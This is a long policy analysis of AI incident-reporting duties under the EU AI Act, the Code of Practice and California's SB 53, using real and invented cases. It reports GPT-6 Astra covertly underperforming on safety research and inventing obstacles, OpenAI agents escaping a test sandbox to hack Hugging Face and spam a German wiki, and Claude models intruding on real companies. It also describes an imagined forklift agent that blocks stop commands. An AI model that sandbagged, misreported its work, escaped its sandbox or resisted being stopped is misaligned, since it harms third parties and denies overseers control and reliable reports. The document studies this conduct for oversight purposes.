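| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | No, because property damage can be enough | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
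| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | SB 53 doesn't define loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | It must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury requirement severely limits reports of stolen weights. Thieves might take months to modify a model and use it in an attack, and the developer has no duty to report the theft to Cal OES until it traces the attack back to the theft. The corresponding definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections is broader than the one for incident reports because it also includes damage to property.

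SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out autonomous cyberattacks, escaping control, or acting without supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. It also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

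It's unclear whether the harm itself must reach the threshold for a catastrophe. If terrorists killed 40 people with a chemical weapon that a model helped them make, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised because the attack killed or seriously injured fewer than 51 people. Cal OES could reply that the risk had materialised, even though the attack killed fewer people than it might have. The developer's reading is closer to the text. It would also exclude a thousand separate thefts that together cost $1 billion, since the damage has to come from a single incident.

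A loss of control can be reportable if it causes a single injury, even one that isn't serious. For example, an incident might qualify if a robot run by a frontier model escaped its operator's control and broke someone's arm.

The fourth category is the only one that can apply before any harm has occurred. The model must have deceived the developer, not just a customer, and must have done so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Tests are excluded so that developers don't have to report every successful experiment on deception. The final condition is much stricter, because the model's conduct must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

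### Five cases under both definitions

The table applies these definitions to invented cases, on the assumption that Article 73 is in force for the hiring software and that the other cases involve a frontier model that also counts as having systemic risk in the EU.

| Case | Report required in the EU? | Report required in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects thousands of qualified women because of their sex | Yes, as a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights | No |
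| A man kills himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if the developer establishes or reasonably suspects that its model led to the death | Probably not, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no resulting injury | Yes for a Code signatory, but unclear for other developers | No |
| An AI agent tries to shut down a power station, and an engineer stops it | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that meets the fourth category |
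| Safeguards fail ten times as often as the developer estimated before release, with no known victim | No | No |

The chatbot case depends heavily on causation. The man may have been seriously ill before he first used the product, and the developer might know little about his life outside the conversations. But a signatory doesn't have to prove that he would have lived if he hadn't used the chatbot. If the transcripts show that the model encouraged him, the developer would probably have enough reason to suspect a link.

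The failure rate is the best evidence among these events of whether a pre-release claim was right, but neither definition covers it. Suppose the developer estimated that its safeguards would fail on 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, then examined 200,000 such requests and found 200 failures, or 1 in 1,000. If the estimate were right, the developer would have expected about 20 failures and almost never found more than 40, so the estimate was clearly wrong.

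A reportable death might reveal little about whether a developer's risk estimate was accurate. If the developer had estimated that its chatbot would contribute to one death per 100 million conversations, it would expect about ten deaths in a billion conversations. One report wouldn't contradict that estimate, although the authority would still want to investigate the death.

The developer doesn't have to report the failure rate because both laws require reports only of particular events, most of which involve harm. Some of the 200 people who got past the safeguards may have hurt someone, but the developer sees only their conversations and may never find out. Without evidence of harm, it has no serious incident to report in the EU. California's deception category doesn't make the failure rate reportable either, since safeguards can fail without the model deceiving anyone.

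Discrimination is a partial exception. A provider can show from statistics alone that its hiring software unlawfully rejects women, even if it can't identify which women were affected. The infringement of their rights is itself the harm, so a measured rate of such rejections can be enough to establish a serious incident.

Other duties may still apply in the EU. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the market surveillance authority if it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A Code signatory would probably have to update its Model Report, whereas SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to correct a transparency report.

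### The covert-underperformance case

A November 2026 report from OpenAI is a good test of California's fourth category. The company's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

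OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday use of the model. The model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment and 0.11% of requests about capabilities.

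If OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Astra, the conduct meets some of the conditions. Inventing an obstacle is deceptive, and the people deceived worked for the developer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes another case, in which the model left out data a researcher had requested and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

The exclusion for tests probably covers the matched coding tasks, because OpenAI designed them to find out whether the model would underperform. The everyday cases still count and can support a duty to report, even though the matched tasks are more controlled and measure the problem best.

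It is harder to show that Astra was trying to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Some of the affected work was meant to improve those controls. For example, a project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days until a researcher switched to another model. But a model that secretly does a poor job on safety research hasn't necessarily evaded a control that applies to it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research. According to IT之家, OpenAI considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model hadn't expressed in its reasoning.

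The conduct also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the behaviour, because several further things would have to go wrong before it contributed to a catastrophe. One could argue that the behaviour still met the test, because a developer that relies on AI for safety research may build weaker safeguards or wrongly conclude that a promising method doesn't work. A cautious developer might have reported it anyway. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

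In the EU, a model quietly doing poor work fits the Code's definition of deception fairly well, since that definition includes behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. But deception is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms that trigger a report, so the AI Office would be more likely to learn about it from an updated Model Report. That update could also matter for other claims, because the developer may have used the same model to help test its safeguards. If the model did poor work there, the tests could have missed problems.

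### Narrow triggers and near misses

The main argument for narrow triggers is that authorities can handle only a limited number of reports. The European Commission defends the focus on serious incidents on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive a flow of information that requires no action. If near misses had to be reported, a chatbot with a billion conversations a week and one near miss in every 100,000 would produce 10,000 reports a week, which even a much larger AI Office would struggle to investigate.

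Near misses are also hard to define. Almost any refused request for attack code could have led to a serious incident if the refusal had failed, but the authority would learn from the report only that the safeguard had worked. A broad duty to report near misses might make careful developers look worse than careless ones, since a company that examines more conversations will find more of them.

A near miss can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. If an AI agent starts shutting down a power station and an engineer happens to notice in time to prevent damage, the event still disproves the developer's claim that the agent can't take such actions. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they can reveal a high failure rate much sooner.

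Other laws already require reports of some events that haven't caused harm. The EU's cybersecurity directive covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, and its directive on critical infrastructure covers those that could significantly disrupt essential services. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) proposes that operators of essential services report cyber breaches likely to have a significant impact, even if they haven't had one yet. California's deception category is broadly similar but covers only one kind of warning sign.

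The Code takes a more limited approach. It requires signatories to include in a serious-incident report any patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably assume are connected to the incident, and it gives data on near misses as an example. This could help investigators understand an incident, but they would receive the data only after one had occurred. A signatory that recorded 1,000 near misses but no serious incident would have no incident report to include them in.

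The volume of near misses is a good reason not to require a separate report for each one, but it doesn't rule out regular totals. A developer could tell the authority every quarter how many near misses it had found, how it defined them and how many uses it had checked. The authority would then learn of the tenfold failure rate even if nobody had found a victim. The developer could report individual cases only when a safeguard that its safety case relied on had failed. Totals from different companies would be hard to compare, and a developer could still reduce its own total by looking less carefully, though the number of uses checked would make this easier to spot.

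## Filing the report and what the authority does with it

Once a developer decides an event is reportable, it has between 24 hours and 15 days to tell an authority. The deadlines for high-risk systems very probably won't apply before December 2027, but those in the Code of Practice and SB 53 already do.

| Rules | What happened | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
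| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | As above |
| Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | As above |
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
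| Code | Intermediate report on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks | The initial report |
| Code | Final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The developer discovers the risk |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days, to Cal OES | The developer discovers the incident |

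The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably led to the harm, so a provider that knows this on the second day can't wait until the fifteenth. Model developers that haven't signed the Code have no fixed deadline, because Article 55 only requires them to report "without undue delay".

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A California State Assembly analysis described the period as starting at the incident, but under the final statute it starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could be months later.

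Providers must report a widespread infringement within two days instead of 15. An infringement is widespread if, for example, it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where the provider is based. A hiring tool that rejects women in several countries could meet that test, so its provider would have two days to report, even though evidence of discrimination usually takes months to build up. The provider can file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, for which Article 73 sets no deadline.

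### What a report must contain

The California Business and Professions Code, which now contains SB 53's reporting rules, lists four items for an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could arguably provide all four without naming the model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that members of the public can report incidents through the same channel.

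The EU's rules for models call for much more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists nine items. Seven belong in the initial report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the signatory's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The other two are any related patterns found in monitoring and a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed. If a signatory doesn't yet know something, it has to say so in the report.

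The signatory must supply the last two items in its intermediate reports as they become available, and in the final report at the latest. But the 60 days for the final report start only when the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risk. The Code sets no deadline for adopting those measures.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025. According to act legal, one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that it lacks one.

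The only form for high-risk systems so far is a draft, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has fields for the software version, the estimated number of users affected and the root cause. A provider can also close a case by explaining why the event wasn't reportable, so it can safely report early.

One question on the draft form comes close to asking whether a pre-release claim was wrong. The provider must state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and, if so, whether the assessment is "still adequate". It can tick "Yes", but it must also give the results of the review and affirm that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge.

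To check a claim properly, a reader needs four facts that few of these reports will contain.

| What the reader needs | EU draft form for high-risk systems | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or software version | Yes | Yes, since "the model" normally means the relevant version | No |
| Amount of use | No, only how many users the incident affected | No | No |
| Similar events | No | Yes, if monitoring found a connected pattern, which can include near misses | No |
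| Relevant earlier test result | No | No, but the AI Office can request it | No |

The version matters because an injury caused by version 4 doesn't contradict a test of version 3, although the authority would want to know whether anyone had tested version 4. The number of reports can be lower than the number of incidents, because a signatory may combine similar incidents into one report if they happen close together.

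### One incident from discovery to final report

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, built on its own frontier model, for running driverless forklifts. The developer has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer in California. It stated in its Model Report that the agent obeys stop commands, because the agent did so in all 5,000 tests. Article 73 doesn't apply because the Omnibus moved machinery to a separate set of rules, so in the EU only the duties for models matter.

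On 1 March 2027, staff at a warehouse in Rotterdam tell the agent to stop. The agent blocks the command to finish a delivery, and a forklift hits a worker, who goes to hospital. The warehouse complains to the developer on 4 March, but the developer assumes the brakes failed. On 9 March, its engineers read the logs and find the blocked command.

At this point the developer has until 24 March to report to both the AI Office and Cal OES, because both allow 15 days for an injury of this kind. The worker dies on 12 March. This brings the EU deadline forward to 19 March, ten days after the developer learned of its model's involvement, but doesn't change California's. The AI Office could argue that the developer became aware on 4 March, since it knew by then that its agent had been driving, which would make the report due on 14 March.

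California's 24-hour deadline may apply as well. If the engineers realise on 9 March that the agent could block a stop command at another warehouse the next day, the developer has to warn an appropriate authority, probably a Dutch safety agency or the police, by 10 March. SB 53 makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which leaves some doubt about whether the developer must also report to Cal OES. It probably must, because Cal OES needs to know about an incident to review it.

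The developer files its initial EU report on 19 March and its California report on 24 March. Because the incident is still unresolved, it must send the AI Office intermediate reports by 16 April and 14 May. While preparing them, it searches its logs and finds 40 other occasions when the agent blocked a stop command and nobody got hurt. The Code requires it to include this pattern. In California it may file an amended report, but doesn't have to.

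By 28 May the developer has retrained the model, fitted a stop control that the agent can't reach and reassessed the risk. The incident now counts as resolved, so the final report is due by 27 July, almost five months after the accident.

The AI Office would then know that the agent had blocked 41 stop commands in use, and it could find out that the agent had obeyed all 5,000 in testing. It might not know how many stop commands customers had given, because the Code doesn't require the developer to report that number. If customers had given a million, the agent failed about once in 24,000 commands, and 5,000 tests had an 81% chance of missing the problem. The developer had tested too little to support its claim and should run a larger test.

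If customers had given only 20,000 stop commands, the agent would have failed about once in every 490. At that rate, the chance of it passing all 5,000 tests would be less than one in 20,000, so it would almost certainly have behaved differently during testing, perhaps because it recognised the tests. In that case, a larger test of the same kind wouldn't help.

### The investigation

After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, the provider must inform the authorities first. Examples of such alterations in the European Commission's draft guidance include updating the software involved, changing log files and overwriting training data. Under the draft, providers should also answer the authorities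 within 24 hours.

The provider has to notify the authority, but it doesn't need permission to fix the system. If software for sorting emergency patients is sending people with heart attacks home, the company can inform the authority in the morning and install a fix by noon. It should keep a copy of the old version, because otherwise nobody can repeat the original accuracy test on the software that failed. Article 73 doesn't explicitly require a copy, and the Code has no matching rule for models, so the version of the forklift agent that killed the worker might no longer exist by the time the AI Office wanted to test it.

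A national authority has seven days from receiving a report to take "appropriate measures", which under EU product law can include a recall. It may have to decide before the provider knows the root cause. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect them. Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, those bodies can have the authority organise a test of the system.

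National authorities must also tell the Commission about every serious incident, even if they take no action. This should let the Commission see patterns that no single country could, such as one medical triage tool failing in five countries. But the draft guidance covers the Commission's role in only one unfinished line about an alert system.

If the same company makes both the model and the high-risk system, the report goes to the AI Office instead, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. For example, if a company based in Ireland sold hiring software that rejected women in Poland, the office would inform the Irish authority, but the Polish authority might not find out.

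The European Union gave the AI Office stronger powers over these systems in the Omnibus. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to give access to a system and explain it, and require it to keep data. An order to keep data would be especially useful for checking accuracy, because companies may otherwise delete logs after six months. A company that doesn't comply can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

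The AI Office has separate powers over models. Under *Section 5* of the EU AI Act, it could begin the forklift investigation by requesting documents. These would include the results of the 5,000 tests, because signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. If the documents weren't enough, the AI Office could test the model itself under *Article 92*.

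Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the article doesn't specifically require an evaluation before this much harsher step, though it must be necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

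California's follow-up is much weaker. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand documents, test a model or order a correction. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025). In the forklift case, Cal OES would have the contents of four fields, but it couldn't use SB 53 to make the developer disclose the number of similar events.

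### Who can read the reports

Neither Article 73 nor the Code requires anyone to publish an incident report. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Under the article, confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, but Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that in practice the article favours secrecy. The public could still learn about some cases, because when the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules for a high-risk system it supervises, it must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision.

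In California, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require reports to be sent to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving some of them.

The two governments may have trouble sharing what they learn. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets EU authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 doesn't include foreign authorities among those to whom Cal OES may send reports. The AI Office could therefore know about all 41 blocked stop commands while Cal OES had only a short statement about one death.

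Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's public list of agency reports, showed none filed by August 2026.

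A detailed annual report could show that developers as a group were too optimistic, but not that a particular developer's claim was wrong, because readers wouldn't know whose model was involved. If every large developer had called a harmful loss of control extremely unlikely and Cal OES reported three in one year, at least one of them was probably wrong. But so few companies train models above California's threshold that a useful description of an incident could reveal who was responsible, so Cal OES may say very little.

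### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep parts of these reports secret. The Code's root cause analysis includes the inputs that led to the harm. If someone tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, publishing the analysis could show others how to do the same. Reports may also contain details about victims.

Companies are also likely to be more candid if their reports are kept confidential. A developer that expects journalists and injured customers' lawyers to read its report will probably write as little as the law allows. The Commission partly addresses this concern by not treating a report as an admission of fault.

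But secrecy prevents other developers from learning about problems their own models may share. If a competitor's forklift agent had the same fault, its developer would have good reason to repeat its tests and update its Model Report, but might never hear about the Rotterdam case unless the press reported it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. The goal strongly affects whether reports should be confidential. Confidentiality probably helps if an authority mainly wants companies to tell it about dangers quickly, but if the public is supposed to be able to check companies' claims, someone has to name the model publicly.

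A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full report confidential but publish a few facts once the developer had fixed the problem: the model version, the kind of harm, the number of similar events, how much the model had been used, and whether the developer still stood by its original risk assessment. In the forklift case, readers would learn that the agent had blocked 41 stop commands and killed one person, which would be of little use to an attacker.

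This would still reduce candour somewhat, since the developer might have searched its logs less thoroughly for the 40 other cases if it had expected the total to become public.

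## How the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 were handled

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the open internet and interfered with unrelated websites and companies. These incidents were the first serious trial of the new reporting rules. They are also relevant to the developers' safety claims, because both companies had believed their hacking tests were isolated from outside systems.

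### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment through a flaw in a software service that many tests shared. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

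OpenAI had several warnings before this. On 26 May agents in other runs had used the same service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

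Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led to a new investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among recovered files, and Hugging Face confirmed that the credentials matched those stolen. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, exactly eight weeks after its agents had first reached the internet through the shared service.

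In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. This is only partly right, because the alert of 19 July concerned events that were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, but probably not as quickly.

METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, investigated the agents' behaviour with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process (METR, 2026). The public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let a test continue in June.

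### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It started on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data.
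- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

An outside partner had built these tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this was false. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic wrote to the three companies on 27 July, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything either.

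In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its first search had caught three of the four incidents now known, even though Anthropic had complete records and a strong reason to look.

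The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a fifth incident involving Claude on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute said Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outsiders revealed the other two OpenAI incidents. In June, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. According to Business Today (2026), the site's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June and spent tens of hours deleting pages by hand. At one point the agents were creating about 400 pages a day and the moderator was deleting about 100. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks.

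Reuters reported that in late August two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 of these edits. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) described further discoveries by the same group, the Nightingale collective, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

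On 11 September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts.

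| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | Delay | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | 9 days until OpenAI knew | Yes |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months | Unclear |
| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | Unclear |
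| German wiki (OpenAI) | June | The moderator saw the posts on 2 June. Outside researchers traced them to AI agents in late August | Nearly 3 months until the researchers found them | No |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Outside researchers, who published on 11 September | About 4 months | No formal report, but OpenAI and the office were in contact |

The Commission's statement in November that it had received incident reports might refer to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but this isn't certain.

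### Did EU law require reports?

Bastians and Herbosch considered the Hugging Face incident reportable but warned in October that future incidents may not be. The other events of 2026 suggest their concern is justified.

The Hugging Face incident was a relatively clear case for reporting. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and its agents had broken into another company's live systems. One of the two models was a commercial product, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the whole episode was research outside the scope of the Act.

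That argument is more plausible when a company has never released the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models anyway and that companies can't assume otherwise. Anthropic's third intrusion involved only an internal research model. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, Anthropic might have had to report the break-ins by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 but not the third, a similar break-in by a model of roughly equal ability.

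The wiki incident probably wasn't reportable under either the Act or the Code. DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages, so the agents didn't need to break in, and the known harm was a volunteer's lost evenings. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith, and that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. This explains why OpenAI left the wiki out of that report, but not why it didn't file a separate one.

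Yet the wiki edits may be better evidence than the Hugging Face break-in of how well OpenAI controlled its agents. The break-in lasted three days, while the edits continued for about three weeks and left thousands of public traces. A rule that requires reporting only when an incident causes harm gives developers no reason to report this kind of failure, even when it shows how well they control their agents.

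The RubyGems incident is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. OpenAI arguably should have reported an attempted cyberattack if the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, but it had little to report if they only downloaded public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, but said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. This was not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv inferred from the pattern of reports that OpenAI might be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly.

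The Commission had already warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. It has since questioned both companies but has so far issued no fines or corrective orders. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expected orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thought that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

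The same article describes three channels for alerting the AI Office, none of them suited to someone like the wiki's moderator. The general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which include incident reporting for general-purpose models. A second channel accepts them, but only from companies that build their own systems on the model in question. The third, an anonymous whistleblower tool, is for people with a professional connection to the developer. The moderator could still have written to the AI Office, but would have had no formal right to complain that OpenAI hadn't filed a report. This gap is odd, given that victims and outside researchers uncovered most of OpenAI's incidents.

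### Why California's law didn't apply

SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, so the problem in California was the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached much the same conclusion within days of OpenAI's announcement. Three of the four categories require injury or large-scale harm, and the hack caused neither. Only the fourth, for models that deceive their developer, could still apply, and it has several conditions.

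Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but could also have simply used every means available. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the hack was too far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage to meet it easily.

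OpenAI's later technical report somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. OpenAI's agents had used forged credentials to take control of the company's own software, which looks more like deception than like finding an unsecured way in. OpenAI also called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and a "critical shift in the security landscape". A state official could reasonably cite those words as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The state's reading is still defensible, but a developer shouldn't need this much legal analysis to know whether it must report that its models hacked another company.

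Anthropic's incidents fit the deception category even less well. Nobody is known to have been physically injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of what it had done.

Scott Wiener believes that Governor Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and then signed the narrower SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, which would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or the failure of a safeguard. In their view, a law should not make companies establish deception or increased risk before they report, because the purpose of a report is to produce the information needed to decide those questions.

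A test like Arnold and Llerena's would have covered the Hugging Face hack and probably the wiki incident. It would also be vague, so companies might report everything or almost nothing, depending on how cautious they were. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let a regulator refine the definition over time, and would also let companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports.

### OpenAI's proposal to extend the law

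On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The proposal would add a monitoring duty that California's SB 53 now lacks, but only for models before release.

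The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face and Anthropic intrusions. The companies involved had disclosed all but one of these before OpenAI wrote to California. The definition is a much worse fit for the two incidents that outsiders later revealed.

| Incident | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under OpenAI's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | The state said no | Yes |
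| Anthropic's intrusions | Probably, at least where the model was a commercial one | Probably not | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | No | Probably not, because anyone could edit the site |
| RubyGems | Arguably, if the agents attacked the registry | No | Only if the agents' conduct could have exposed confidential information |

California does not appear to have amended SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident since then. The two laws on auditors that it passed in September address a different problem.

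### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's public nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

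OpenAI's own timeline gives some support to the allegation about missed signs. Staff investigated agents' suspicious activity on 27 June but let the test continue, and the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is much less clear that this makes the earlier assurances unlawful. OpenAI did have monitoring, which produced the alerts in June and July, so the court may have to decide what a reasonable member of the public would have taken constant oversight to mean.

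Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed. The number is difficult to interpret because the public doesn't know how many test runs the 80 incidents came from or how the state decided what to count. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack, which could still be true if the other 79 incidents were lesser ones.

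OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. Anthropic's disclosures partly support OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI told the public less than it knew.

### What the incidents revealed about earlier claims

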